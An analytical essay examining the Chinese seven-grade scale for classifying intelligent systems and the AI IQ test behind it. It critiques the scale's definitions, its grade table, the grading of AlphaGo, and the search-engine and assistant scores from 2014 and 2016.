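# Grading AI Systems by Level: The Chinese Seven-Grade Scale and the Weaknesses of Staged Taxonomies

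## Background: why grade AI systems, and the four abilities behind the Chinese scale

The seven-grade scale classifies intelligent systems from 0 to 6 according to whether they can take in, output, store and create knowledge. Feng Liu, Yong Shi and Ying Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, meant the scale to cover everything from a stone to an all-knowing being, with household appliances, phones and people in between. A test called the AI IQ underlies the grades. It scores machines and people from 0 to 100 on the same questions and is unrelated to the ordinary human IQ scale.

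Liu and colleagues wanted to find out whether artificial intelligence threatens to overtake people, and they treated this as a measurement problem. If machines and people took the same test every year, the results would trace two curves. The human curve would rise slowly, and the yearly scores would show whether the machthe machines' curve climbed steeply and crossed it or came ever closer without passing it. They argued that this comparison was held back because no single description of an intelligent system fitted both a search engine and a child. They proposed one, the standard intelligence model, and the grades follow from it.

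### The authors and their papers

Feng Liu has a doctorate in computing from Beijing Jiaotong University and works on IQ tests for AI and the relation between the Internet and the brain. Yong Shi directed the Research Center on Fictitious Economy and Data Science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shi's fields include data mining and multiple-criteria decision making, the study of how to choose between options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. Ying Liu, an associate professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studies electronic commerce and Internet data.

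The project began as a study of the Internet. Liu and Shi (2014) presented it at a conference in Moscow in June 2014, in *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm*. In slides of the same title, Liu (2014) argued that the Internet is becoming more like the human brain in structure and function, and proposed an "Internet IQ" for search engines, social networks, e-mail and similar services. The four abilities already appear in this early work as obtaining, retaining, innovating and feeding back knowledge.

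The question of whether AI will overtake people entered this work over the following year. *World Search Engine IQ Test Based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithms* (Liu, Shi and Wang, 2015) still dealt with search engines. *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (Liu and Shi, 2015) opened with the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines will surpass people in 2045. By December 2015 the starting point was the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates, and *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) had expanded the four abilities into a model of any intelligent system, with a first classification into types. The seven grades followed in 2017, and in December of that year *Three IQs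 of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) returned to the "threat theory".

So the list of abilities predates the question it is now used to answer. The terms "acquiring", "holding" and "feeding back" knowledge fit a search engine very well, because it takes a query, holds an index and returns a result. The papers mostly assume that the same terms also identify what would make an AI system dangerous, which is a separate question.

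Shi co-edited the proceedings of the Moscow conference and was editor-in-chief of both journals that printed the later papers, the *International Journal of Information Technology and Decision Making* and the *Annals of Data Science*. *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the *Annals* in June 2017. Editors do publish in their own journals, and we can't judge the quality of the review from Shi's roles, but they make publication weaker evidence than usual that independent specialists accepted the scale.

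Liu and Shi thought a new test was necessary because the existing ones did not produce quantitative results. In the Turing test, a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Liu and Shi objected in April 2015 that the result depends too heavily on the judge, and that a pass or a fail doesn't measure how far a machine is from a person or how fast the gap is changing. That December, they extended the objection to newer proposals, including a visual Turing test for image recognition and the Lovelace 2.0 test, in which a machine has to produce stories, poems and pictures. They argued that such tests cover at most one aspect of intelligence, and that none of them measures what percentage of human intelligence a machine has reached.

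### Ordinal scales, cumulative scales and capability profiles

A percentage of human intelligence is a lot to ask for. Whether anyone can have it depends on the kind of scale in use.

An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances. Finishing places in a race form such a scale, since the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by a minute. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), gives the hardness of minerals as the classic example and puts scales of intelligence in the same class. Averages on an ordinal scale are inaccurate to the extent that its steps differ in size, though Stevens conceded that psychologists often get useful results by averaging anyway.

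Temperature in Celsius carries more information than a ranking, since equal intervals stand for equal differences. But an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Liu and Shi's claim that the best search engine had not reached half the intelligence of a six-year-old therefore requires a scale with a true zero. Stevens thought that people who measure intelligence need not define what zero intelligence would mean. The grades are easier to defend if readers treat them only as an order, in which the step from grade 2 to grade 3 may be trivial and the step from 4 to 5 enormous.

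On a cumulative scale, each level includes every ability of the levels below it. School arithmetic comes close to this. A child who can do long division can almost certainly multiply, and a child who can multiply can add, so a teacher who knows the hardest thing a child can do can infer the rest. Trochim's *Guttman Scaling*, a chapter of a research-methods textbook, applies the same rule to questionnaires, so that someone who scores four on a ten-item scale should have agreed with the first four items. Researchers test whether a set of items is cumulative by collecting answers, sorting them and counting the exceptions, and they seldom find a perfect case. Listing levels in rising order does not make them cumulative. Liu and colleagues describe most of their grades as the grade below plus one more ability, which is a claim about which combinations of abilities occur in the world.

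A capability profile scores each ability separately, as a school report gives a mark for each subject. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles two OpenAI models on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 out of 100 in total, against 27 for GPT-4, from 2023. The total alone doesn't show that GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what has been learned.

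*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, goes further and proposes no overall mark. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, people and machines would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the machine's result would be the share of people it outperforms. The human sample would be adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the population.

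A single level can still summarize systems well when their profiles of abilities have the same shape. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports that recent AI systems differ in overall capability but have profiles of broadly the same shape across eight dimensions, with language and memory for facts among the strongest and action planning among the weakest. A single level is harder to justify for the seven-grade scale, which ranks refrigerators, websites, a Go-playing program and people together, because there is no reason to expect their profiles to have a common shape.

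### The standard intelligence model

Liu and Shi built their model in December 2015 from parts of three older sources. They also considered the Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, but left it out because it covers little beyond calculation.

Liu and Shi took input and output from the mathematician John von Neumann. His 1945 report on a planned computer, the EDVAC, divided the machine into a calculator, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output, and nearly all later computers follow this plan. Liu and Shi concluded from this that an intelligent system must exchange something with its surroundings, because only then is it "living".

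David Wechsler, the psychologist behind a widely used family of human intelligence tests, defined intelligence as a comprehensive ability to respond to the environment purposefully and with rational thinking. He held that its elements are "not completely independent, but they are different in nature", and the Chinese scale tests several abilities at once for this reason.

The third source is a knowledge-management scheme that ranks data, information, knowledge and wisdom, which Liu and Shi trace to a 1982 article by Harlan Cleveland. Data are recorded symbols for quantities, places and relations. Information is data processed so that it has meaning and helps with a decision. Knowledge is the valuable part of information, after people have processed it and combined it with what they already know. Wisdom is the ability to solve problems with the other three, and using it changes the stock of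 all three. From wisdom, Liu and Shi took creation, which they considered more important than holding knowledge.

The result is a definition by four characteristics, which Liu and colleagues repeated in 2017 with small changes:

1. Input (I in the 2017 formulas): the system can acquire data, information and knowledge from outside, by sound, image, text or other channels.
2. Mastery (S): it can turn what it acquires into knowledge held inside the system.
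3. Creation (C): in response to what comes in, it can use the knowledge it holds to associate, imagine, guess or discover laws, and so form new knowledge.
4. Output (O): it can pass what it has produced to the outside world, or change that world.

Read strictly, the definition admits only systems with all four characteristics. It would exclude both a refrigerator with a fixed program and a stone, yet the paper classifies both as types of intelligent system. The model makes more sense if a system can lack any of the four. That reading also explains how the model could produce a scale, since the grades record which characteristics a system has and, for mastery, whether what it has mastered can grow.

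Liu and Shi borrowed a scheme meant to distinguish data, information and knowledge, but "for simplicity" they called all three knowledge. In their model, an air conditioner that reads a temperature therefore takes in knowledge in the same sense as a student who follows a lecture. This lets one model cover both appliances and people, but it is also why reaching the lower grades means so little.

The model also leaves out purpose, which comes first in Wechsler's definition but appears in none of the four characteristics. It covers what a system knows and what it can invent, but not what it tries to bring about. For a project about the threat from AI, this seems to me the more serious of the two gaps.

 

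Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks or how well it agrees with human values. They consider both necessary for judging whether a system is safe. The four abilities would not show whether a system is harmful, since a machine could pass the human curve and do no harm, or fall well below it and do a great deal.

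### Two parts added to von Neumann's five

Once they had the model, Liu and Shi asked what von Neumann's design lacked and added two components. They named the enlarged design the Liufeng-Shiyong architecture, after themselves. In 2017, Liu and colleagues called it an expanded von Neumann architecture.

One addition is an innovation generator, which finds new elements and rules in the knowledge already in memory and writes them back to memory. The calculator and control unit can then use them, and the output device can pass them on.

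This describes a result but not how a machine would achieve it. The parts in von Neumann's design are pieces of equipment with known workings. An engineer can open a computer and point to the memory, but not to an innovation generator, because a program that looks for new regularities in data runs on the same calculator and memory as a payroll program. Including an innovation generator in the design is a reminder that creation matters, but an assessor can tell whether a system has one only by looking at what the system produces.

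The other addition is a knowledge store outside the machine, such as a cloud database, that many systems share. Ordinary external storage, in this account, serves a single system. With a shared store, a system has three sources of knowledge: the outside world, other systems, and its own innovation. Together, the systems build a general knowledge base that changes as each adds to it.

Sharing differs from the four abilities because it is a relation between systems. A laptop gains it by joining a network, without any change to what the laptop can do alone. Yet the grades depend on it. The shared store also makes it unclear what counts as mastery, since the model does not specify whether a robot that looks up a fact in the cloud holds that fact. Designers of newer tests face the same difficulty with AI models that use tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in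 tools, but they admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Creation in terms of sets

Creation separates people from the machines in the 2017 grading, so a good deal hangs on its definition. The most exact version is the one from December 2015, where Liu and Shi describe an abstract machine, M, with eleven elements. Four of them are sets of knowledge:

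- K, an infinite set, holds all knowledge of the characteristics and laws of the real world.
- K_S, a finite part of K, holds what all intelligent systems currently share.
- K_M, also finite and also part of K, holds what the machine has.
- K_N, a part of K_M, holds what the machine created itself and did not import from K_S.

Three more elements list the forms that knowledge can take, such as text, sound or temperature, and the forms the machine can accept as input and produce as output. The last four elements are functions. If the machine can identify an item's form, the input function merges the item with K_M when K_M already contains it and adds it when K_M does not. If the machine cannot identify the form, K_M stays the same and the function returns a failure mark. The output function does the corresponding work for items leaving the machine. The control function copies, deletes, transforms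 and sorts the contents of K_M, and its results still belong to K_M. The innovation function produces elements that belong to K but to neither K_M nor K_S, and the machine can then store them.

A machine creates when it arrives at something true about the world that was new to it and absent from the shared stock of knowledge. The merits of this definition are that it does not mention inspiration or consciousness, treats people and machines alike, and rules out both repetition and mere rearrangement.

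It is hard to apply, because someone has to establish that a new element belongs to K and is absent from K_S. No one has a list of all true knowledge to check K against, and it is unclear what K_S contains. If K_S holds only what every intelligent system has, it is tiny, and a machine that rediscovers a little-known theorem counts as a creator. If K_S is the general knowledge base that all systems build up together, the examiner must search everything that anyone has recorded. Liu and Shi don't say who should make either check or how.

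The 2015 definition also has trouble with simple cases. Suppose a program multiplies two large numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The program has created knowledge by that definition, because the product is true, the machine did not already hold it, and it was not in the common stock. In 2017 Liu and colleagues used almost the same case to argue the opposite. They imagined a program that picks two random numbers between 1 million and 100 million, multiplies them, and repeats this 361 times, the number of points on a Go board. They wrote that the resulting list may never have appeared in human history, but that the process is mechanical and shows no creativity.

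A defender could argue that multiplying only transforms what the machine holds, because the product was already implicit in the rules of arithmetic. By that reasoning, mathematicians create nothing when they prove a theorem, because every theorem is implicit in its axioms. The argument also conflicts with the definition, which makes K_M finite, whereas arithmetic has infinitely many consequences. By 2017 the account also relied on the condition that the process must not be mechanical, but it included no test for this.

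The demand for truth causes a different problem. The AI IQ test requires stories as evidence of creation, but a short story is not a law of the real world, so it is hard to see how it could belong to K. Burnell and colleagues avoid these difficulties by leaving creativity out of their ten faculties. They note that people commonly expect a creative product to be both new and good, and that judgments of quality are subjective and vary from field to field, especially when the product is entirely new. They would instead test related abilities, such as problem solving and switching between ways of thinking.

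The authors made the judgment themselves, without an outside examiner. They decided that AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was not creative, because people had trained it and it chose its moves by internal rules in response to its opponent's. Feldman (2017), in *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI*, a report for the supercomputing site TOP500, replied that human players also learn from other people and choose their moves in response to an opponent's. Feldman welcomed the attempt to measure AI but concluded that the authors seemed to reserve creativity for humans.

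## The seven grades, rule by rule

Creation is the last step on the scale before a godlike limit, so the verdict on AlphaGo also decided whether any machine had yet reached the same grade as people. Liu and Shi first published the steps below creation as a set of types in December 2015, together with their abstract machine M.

### The types of 2015

Four properties of the machine determine its type. Its store of knowledge, K_M, can be empty, fixed or growing. The part of that knowledge it created itself, K_N, can be empty or not. Its lists of input forms and output forms can each be empty too, in which case the machine has no input or no output, respectively.

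- Type 0: both lists are empty, whatever the store contains. The examples are stones and blocks of iron.
- Type 1: the system has input, output and a fixed store, and creates nothing. Intelligent refrigerators, air conditioners and sweeping robots belong here.
- Type 2: the system has input, output and a growing store, and creates nothing. This type takes in computers, devices that accept upgrades, the whole Internet and the simpler animals.
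- Type 3: the system has input, output and a growing store, and creates. People are the example.
- Type 9: every other combination.

The jump from 3 to 9 keeps the leftover combinations out of the ranking. Three states of the store and two of each of the other three properties make 24 combinations. Type 0 covers six, and types 1, 2 and 3 cover one each, which leaves 15 for type 9. Three of the 15 contradict the model, because created knowledge is part of the store and an empty store can't contain any. Liu and Shi wrote that type 9 is absent from the real world or hard to find there, but gave no evidence for this.

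Their descriptions of the types are also looser than their table, which requires both lists to be non-empty for types 1 to 3. The descriptions require only one to be non-empty. A device with a fixed store that takes in information but never gives any out is therefore type 9 by the table and type 1 by the description.

In type 0 and the later grades, a system's type depends partly on who is testing it. Liu and Shi noted that a system might exchange nothing with the person testing it and still react to other systems. They regarded such a system as relatively non-intelligent and left it in type 0, along with stones.

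### The table of 2017

Liu and colleagues turned the types into grades in 2017. They split type 2 by whether a system shares its knowledge and made the godlike limit the top grade. They also renumbered the mixtures from 9 to 0, so the stones moved up to 1.

The conditions use f(I), f(O), f(S) and f(C) for a system's ability in input, output, mastery and creation. A value of zero means that the system lacks that ability. α is the amount of knowledge in the store, and the conditions concern whether it stays fixed or grows with time. The examples below follow the restatement in Liu and Shi (2018), *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics Based on the Evolution of Population Knowledge Base*.

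| Grade | Condition | In plain words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | f(I) > 0 and f(O) = 0, or f(I) = 0 and f(O) > 0 | Takes knowledge in or gives it out, but not both | None |
| 1 | f(I) = 0, f(O) = 0 | Exchanges nothing with a human tester | Stones, sticks, pieces of iron, drops of water |
| 2 | f(I) > 0, f(O) > 0, f(S) = α > 0 with α fixed, f(C) = 0; other systems cannot share its knowledge | Interacts, but its store never grows | Floor-cleaning robots; older refrigerators, air conditioners and washing machines |
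| 3 | f(I) > 0, f(O) > 0, f(S) = α > 0 with α growing, f(C) = 0 | Interacts, and can gain new programs or data | Home computers, smartphones, stand-alone office software |
| 4 | As for grade 3, and other systems can share its knowledge | Also exchanges knowledge with other systems over a network | Google Brain, Baidu Brain, cloud robots, websites |
| 5 | f(I) > 0, f(O) > 0, f(S) = α > 0 with α growing, f(C) > 0; other systems can share its knowledge | Also creates new knowledge | People |
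| 6 | All four quantities are above zero and approach infinity | Approaches knowing and doing everything | The "God" of Eastern or Western culture |

Google Brain and Baidu Brain are the AI projects of two search companies, and cloud robots are robots that draw on shared online storage. The websites in grade 4 are those with a browser/server design, in which the user's browser shows the pages while a central computer holds the programs and data.

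Some of the examples fit their conditions poorly. By 2018 the household appliances in grade 2 had become "old-fashioned" ones, presumably because newer models accept updates. The grade therefore applies to particular models of washing machine rather than to washing machines in general. Smartphones are harder to explain, because Liu and Shi put them in grade 3, for systems that can gain programs and data without a network, though smartphones mostly exchange information over networks. By the written rule, a connected smartphone belongs in grade 4.

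The 2018 examples include no animals. A dog takes in information, responds to it and learns, so its store grows. If it creates nothing, it belongs in grade 3 with the home computer, or in grade 4 if teaching a puppy counts as sharing. The 2015 version had already grouped the simpler animals with computers, in type 2. The properties in the table cover whether a store grows, but not what it contains or how the system uses it.

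The written description of Grade 5 is stricter than its formula. The formula requires only that f(C) exceed zero, but Liu and Shi also required the system to recognize the value of innovation to people and to apply the results to the development of intelligent systems. A program that produced a new theorem without understanding why mathematicians wanted it would satisfy the formula but not the description. Many people would also fail the description, since few contribute to the development of intelligent systems, so the grade seems to apply to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals.

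Liu and colleagues compared the grades to academic degrees. Two people with doctorates may differ a good deal in ability, but each had to pass certain tests. A modest phone and a powerful computer can share a grade for the same reason. However, universities enforce the order of degrees and seldom admit anyone to a doctorate without an earlier degree, whereas no institution makes engineers give a machine a growing store before they connect it to other machines.

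### The five questions

Behind the table are five yes-or-no questions:

1. Can the system exchange information with a human tester, which means, does it have input and output?
2. Does it have an internal store of knowledge?
3. Can that store be updated and grow?
4. Can the store share knowledge with other artificial intelligence systems?
5. Besides learning from outside, can the system take the initiative to produce new knowledge and share it with other artificial intelligence systems?

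An assessor asks the five questions in order and stops at the first "no". A stone fails the first question and gets grade 1. An old washing machine reacts to its buttons and holds a program, so it passes two questions, but the program never changes, so it gets grade 2. A home computer without a network connection passes three and gets grade 3. A website passes four, and a person passes all five.

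A system can also pass exactly one question, in which case it has no grade. A simple doorbell takes an input, the push, and produces an output, the ring, but it holds no knowledge in any ordinary sense. If its wiring counted as a stored rule, "ring when pressed", then every mechanism would hold knowledge, and the second question would exclude hardly anything that had passed the first.

Grades 0 and 6 don't come from the yes-or-no questions. Grade 0 is for systems that have only input or only output, but the first question treats the two as one item. Grade 6 differs from grade 5 in amount, which the questions don't measure. The paper also defines the grade as a function of the AI IQ score, but the conditions in the table depend only on whether each ability is zero.

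The first question concerns a human tester, so the answer is "no" for a factory controller that exchanges data with other machines but has no screen or buttons for a person. This puts it in grade 1, along with stones. An engineer could move it to grade 2 or higher by connecting a monitor and a keyboard.

The fourth question causes more trouble because the meaning of "sharing" depends on who counts as a partner. The question mentions other artificial intelligence systems. If it is read literally, nobody who lived before such systems existed could pass it, including Shakespeare. He had a growing store and created a great deal, but the table has no row for a creator who does not share.

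The table's wording is wider because it covers any other system M, and in the standard intelligence model M can be a person. On this reading, a washing machine that displays the minutes left in its cycle passes knowledge to another intelligent system, its owner. Every machine with an output does the same, so every machine in grade 3 moves up to grade 4, and grade 2, which excludes sharing, is left empty. Liu and Shi probably meant direct exchange over a network, as their description of grade 4 states. This meaning keeps grades 2, 3 and 4 distinct, but it makes a person's grade depend on the communications equipment of the time.

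### AlphaGo at grade 3

Liu and colleagues illustrated the rules by applying them to AlphaGo. The program can play against people and has an operating system and a data store, so they gave it at least grade 2. Google's engineers had repeatedly upgraded its strategy model through training, and the program had improved between its matches with the European champion and Lee Sedol. They therefore judged that it also had the growing data store required for grade 3.

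They dated the European match to January 2016, but it took place on 5–9 October 2015, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), Google DeepMind's paper on the program. The paper appeared in January 2016. The error doesn't affect the grade, since the program improved between the two matches either way.

The evidence for grade 4 was mixed. AlphaGo could spread its calculations over many networked processors. Silver and colleagues report that the version that played in October used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. But Liu and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo did not have all the characteristics of the grade, because Google kept it in confidential research and did not let it accept challenges online.

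Accepting challenges online is an odd test of sharing, because it means playing against people, which AlphaGo already did in person, and doesn't require the program to give its knowledge to another machine. The test also depends on a company's decision, since Google could have given AlphaGo a case for grade 4 by opening the program to the public, without changing its code. Something close to this had happened before the paper came out in June 2017. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an updated AlphaGo played 60 online games against professionals, under the names Magister and Master, and won them all.

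The step to grade 5 depended on creativity, and Liu and colleagues relied on their comparison with the program that multiplies random numbers. That comparison proves that novelty is not enough for creativity, but deciding whether AlphaGo has anything beyond novelty requires examining how it picks a move. Silver and colleagues describe two kinds of neural network, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. A policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability, while a value network estimates who will win from a position. Before each move, AlphaGo explores possible continuations, favoring moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and that have led to good positions so far. It judges the positions it reaches by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. Then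 it plays the move it explored most often.

The multiplying program doesn't compare one product with another, and no product is better than the next. AlphaGo discards most of the moves it considers and keeps those likely to win, and play against an opponent shows whether it chose well. Both programs are mechanical, but so is every other computer program. If a mechanical process can't create, then no computer can reach grade 5, and AlphaGo fails regardless of how it chooses its moves.

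Liu and colleagues did not go that far. They wrote that it would be "more defensible" to say that AlphaGo innovates if, without human help, it could obtain Go data on its own initiative, program itself, simulate games, and use the experience to change its training model and win real contests.

AlphaGo had already done a large part of the last item, since it simulated contests, gained experience and changed as a result. A policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server. It predicted 57 percent of moves correctly on positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its weights shifted toward moves that won. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. Silver and colleagues then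 had it play itself in 30 million further games, took one position from each, and trained the value network on them. They had published this work more than a year before the grading paper appeared.

What AlphaGo lacked was independence from people. It started from human games, and engineers designed the training and ran it. The authors' case is a little better here than Feldman's criticism suggests. When Silver and colleagues tried both policy networks in the finished program, the one trained only on human moves worked better for proposing candidates than the one improved by self-play. They presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training for wins concentrates on a single best one. For judging positions, the value network derived from self-play was the better one. AlphaGo in its 2016 form thus drew its candidate moves from human habits and its judgment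 largely from its own games. (A later version, AlphaGo Zero, dispensed with the human games.)

The self-programming condition is much stricter, and a human Go master probably wouldn't meet it. Masters learn the rules from a teacher, study old games and don't redesign their own brains. Liu and colleagues required self-programming only of the machine. If they had required it of every candidate, humans would not qualify for grade 5.

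In December 2017, Liu and colleagues published a revised scale that made their view of Go part of the test. It counts learning the rules of chess, Go, bridge or video games and playing them at a professional level as mastery of knowledge, so a program can't earn credit for creation through a game, however original its play.

The paper places AlphaGo two grades below people. Because the scale is ordinal, this means only that one grade, which includes websites, lies between them.

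### Problems with the order

A website with a browser/server design outranks AlphaGo because it shares its knowledge, which the table places above everything except creation. A possible reason is that Liu and Shi judge a species' development by its "population knowledge base", the sum of its genes, science and technology, and expect the species whose base grows fastest to win out in competition. On that view, a system that shares what it learns contributes more than an isolated one, even if the isolated one is far more capable. This is a reasonable way to rank contributions to a group, but as a ranking of intelligence it places a bus timetable website above a program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players.

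The bottom of the scale is also out of order. A grade 0 system has either input or output, and a grade 1 system has neither, so the grade 0 system can do strictly more. This problem arose when the leftover category moved from 9 to 0. The number 9 caused no confusion as a label outside the ranking, but 0 looks like the lowest rank.

Liu and Shi defended the empty row by saying that such systems exist only in theory. People in a complete locked-in state are a counterexample. They may hear, understand and remember, but they cannot answer because they have lost all control over their muscles, including those of the eyes. They have input and no output, which meets the condition for grade 0, one grade below the one given to a stone. A music box is a simpler example of the reverse, output without input, unless winding the spring counts as input.

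Grades 3 and 4 overlap. Grade 3 has no condition on sharing, so every system that meets the condition for grade 4 also meets the one for grade 3. That would be normal on a cumulative scale, where an assessor awards the highest grade a system reaches. But the table mixes minimum requirements with exact descriptions, and readers have to work out which are which. Grade 2 requires a fixed store and forbids sharing, so a website does not meet its condition. Grades 2, 3 and 4 all require creation to be zero, so a person meets none of them.

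Grade 6 differs from the other grades because no system can reach it. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) gives the physical reason. Any physical agent has finite memory, processes information at a finite rate, and connects to its surroundings through a channel of finite capacity. An agent without these limits would need infinite energy and size. Finite memory limits mastery, a finite channel limits input and output, and finite computation limits how much a system can create in a given period.

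The wording of grade 6 may not require infinite ability at any given time, because Liu and Shi write that the abilities approach infinity as time goes on. A library that gained one book a year forever would have a collection that approaches infinity, though on every date the collection would be finite and might be quite small. An assessor who watched such a system for a thousand years could not tell whether its growth would ever stop, so no observation could distinguish grade 6 from grade 5.

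Infinite knowledge also need not be complete. A system could know facts about every even number, of which there are infinitely many, and nothing about the odd ones. A system that knew everything could no longer create, because the 2015 definition requires a created item to be new to the machine that creates it. The formula for grade 6, in which mastery and creation both grow without limit, therefore cannot describe an all-knowing being.

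Grade 6 doesn't help classify existing systems, and it makes more sense as the end point of a line of development. Liu and Shi believe that a population's knowledge base moves toward omniscience as time goes to infinity. They call the end of this process the Omega point, after the French thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

### Combinations without a grade

The table covers only some of the 48 possible combinations. Input, output, creation and sharing can each be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The store can be absent, fixed or growing, which brings the total to 16 × 3 = 48.

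Grade 1 takes the 12 combinations with neither input nor output. Grade 0 takes the 24 with only one of the two. So three-quarters of the combinations go to the two lowest grades, one of which is supposed to have no members. The 12 with both input and output contain nearly everything that anyone would want to grade:

| Store | No creation, no sharing | No creation, sharing | Creation, no sharing | Creation, sharing |
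|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | no grade | no grade | no grade | no grade |
| Fixed | grade 2 | no grade | no grade | no grade |
| Growing | grade 3 | grade 4 | no grade | grade 5 |

The 2017 table covers four of the 12 combinations. Grade 6 adds no new combination because it differs from grade 5 only in the size of the abilities.

Liu and colleagues assign such mixtures to grade 0 in their text, as cases that do not occur in reality. This contradicts the table, in which a system with both input and output cannot have grade 0. It also produces some strange rankings. For example, a system that converses, learns and invents, but cannot share its knowledge with other systems, would rank below the stone.

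In the standard intelligence model, a system creates by working on knowledge it already holds, so by definition it cannot create without storing knowledge. This rules out two of the eight combinations, the ones that have creation but no storage, with or without sharing.

The other two combinations without storage arguably exist. The doorbell may be an example of the one without sharing, and a signal repeater, which passes a message from one machine to the next without keeping it, may be an example of the one with sharing. Neither is interesting as a case of intelligence, and a scale could leave them out without much loss.

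An ordinary encyclopedia on a read-only disc can be networked so that other programs can send it questions and get answers. Its contents never change, and it creates nothing. It fails the third of the five questions, so it stops at grade 2, but the definition of grade 2 excludes sharing.

The hardest system to judge is one that creates but has a fixed store. In the 2015 model, a machine may write what it creates into its store. If it always does so, every act of creation enlarges the store, so a creator's store cannot stay fixed. If writing is optional, a system can create something new and then lose it, just as a person who can no longer form lasting memories may make up a joke and forget it within an hour. The same question applies on a far larger scale to language models whose parameters no longer change.

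The last omission is a creator with a growing store who does not share. At least if sharing means exchange over a network, this describes an inventor who works alone on paper and never uses a computer, as well as every inventor who lived before networks existed.

An assessor could close the gaps by treating all the conditions as minimum requirements and stopping at the first one a system fails. The encyclopedia and the creator who forgets would then get grade 2, and the solitary inventor would get grade 3, the same as a home computer. Every system would have a grade, but readers could no longer tell from a grade of 2 or 3 whether a system can create.

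## The AI IQ test beneath the grades

In the AI IQ test, creation is worth more than the other three abilities combined. Liu and Shi set out the scoring in December 2015, with 15 subtests that each carry a fixed share of the total:

| Ability | Subtests and their weights | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text 3%, sound 3%, images 4% | 10% |
| Mastery | General knowledge 6%, translation 3%, calculation 6% | 15% |
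| Creation | Putting things in order 5%; association, storytelling, guessing, picking the odd one out and discovering rules, 12% each | 65% |
| Output | Text 3%, sound 3%, images 4% | 10% |

Twenty psychology experts supplied the weights using the Delphi method, in which panelists give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their estimates.

### Questions, marks and formula

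The input and output questions are very easy. For input, the tester types "1+1=?", reads it aloud and draws it on paper, checking each time whether the system returns the right result. For output, the tester asks for the answer to one plus one in text, in sound and as a picture. Mastery questions are like quiz questions, such as which river is the longest in the world, how much 25 times 4 is, and what the French is for a Chinese word meaning "strength".

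The creation questions vary more. In April 2015 Liu and Shi published the list they had used for the first large run. One question asks for the odd one out among a snake, a tree, a tiger, a dog and a rabbit. Another asks what goes with fish if birds go with the sky. A guessing question describes a wet street full of umbrellas and asks about the weather. For storytelling, the candidate gets a few words, such as sky, rainbow, panda, mountain and hunter. One of the rule-discovery questions lists meats and fish that a cook likes and vegetables the cook dislikes, then asks whether the cook would prefer duck or celery.

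A correct answer within three minutes earns 25 points, so four questions make a subtest score of 100. A search engine has to give the answer in its first result. (The first large run used one question worth 100 points for each input and output subtest. The later question bank holds 40 questions per subtest, from which the tester draws four.) The tester multiplies each subtest score by its weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as

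Q = a × f(I) + b × f(O) + c × f(S) + d × f(C), with a + b + c + d = 100%,

where Q is the AI IQ and the letters a to d are the weights. They gave the letters no values. On the 2015 weights, a and b are 10%, c is 15% and d is 65%.

Google scored 26.5 in 2014. It passed all three input subtests (10 points), answered three of the four general-knowledge questions (4.5), got everything right in translation (3) and calculation (6), and could answer in text but not in sound or pictures (3). It scored nothing on creation. The total for age 6 was 55.5, and most of it came from creation (32.5), with 10 points for input, 3 for mastery and 10 for output.

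### The results of 2014 and 2016

The 2014 test covered 50 search engines from 25 countries and regions, along with people aged 6, 12 and 18. In 2016 the team tested newer systems, including voice assistants, and reused the human scores from 2014.

| Test taker | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 18 | 97 | not retested |
| Age 12 | 84.5 | not retested |
| Age 6 | 55.5 | not retested |
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
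| Duer, Baidu's assistant | – | 37.2 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Sogou | 22 | 32.25 |
| Bing | 13.5 | 31.98 |
| Xiaobing, Microsoft's chatbot | – | 24.48 |
| Siri, Apple's assistant | – | 23.94 |

In 2014 all 50 search engines scored zero on the six subtests listed under creation in the table above. Nineteen of them scored exactly 6, the points given for accepting typed text and answering in text.

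Small differences between machines mean little, because a single question can change their order. In a smaller run that Liu presented in 2014, Google scored 21 points, behind three Chinese engines led by so.com with 25. Liu explained that Google did not offer a tool for image input. The image input subtest is worth 4 points, so passing it would have tied Google with so.com for first place.

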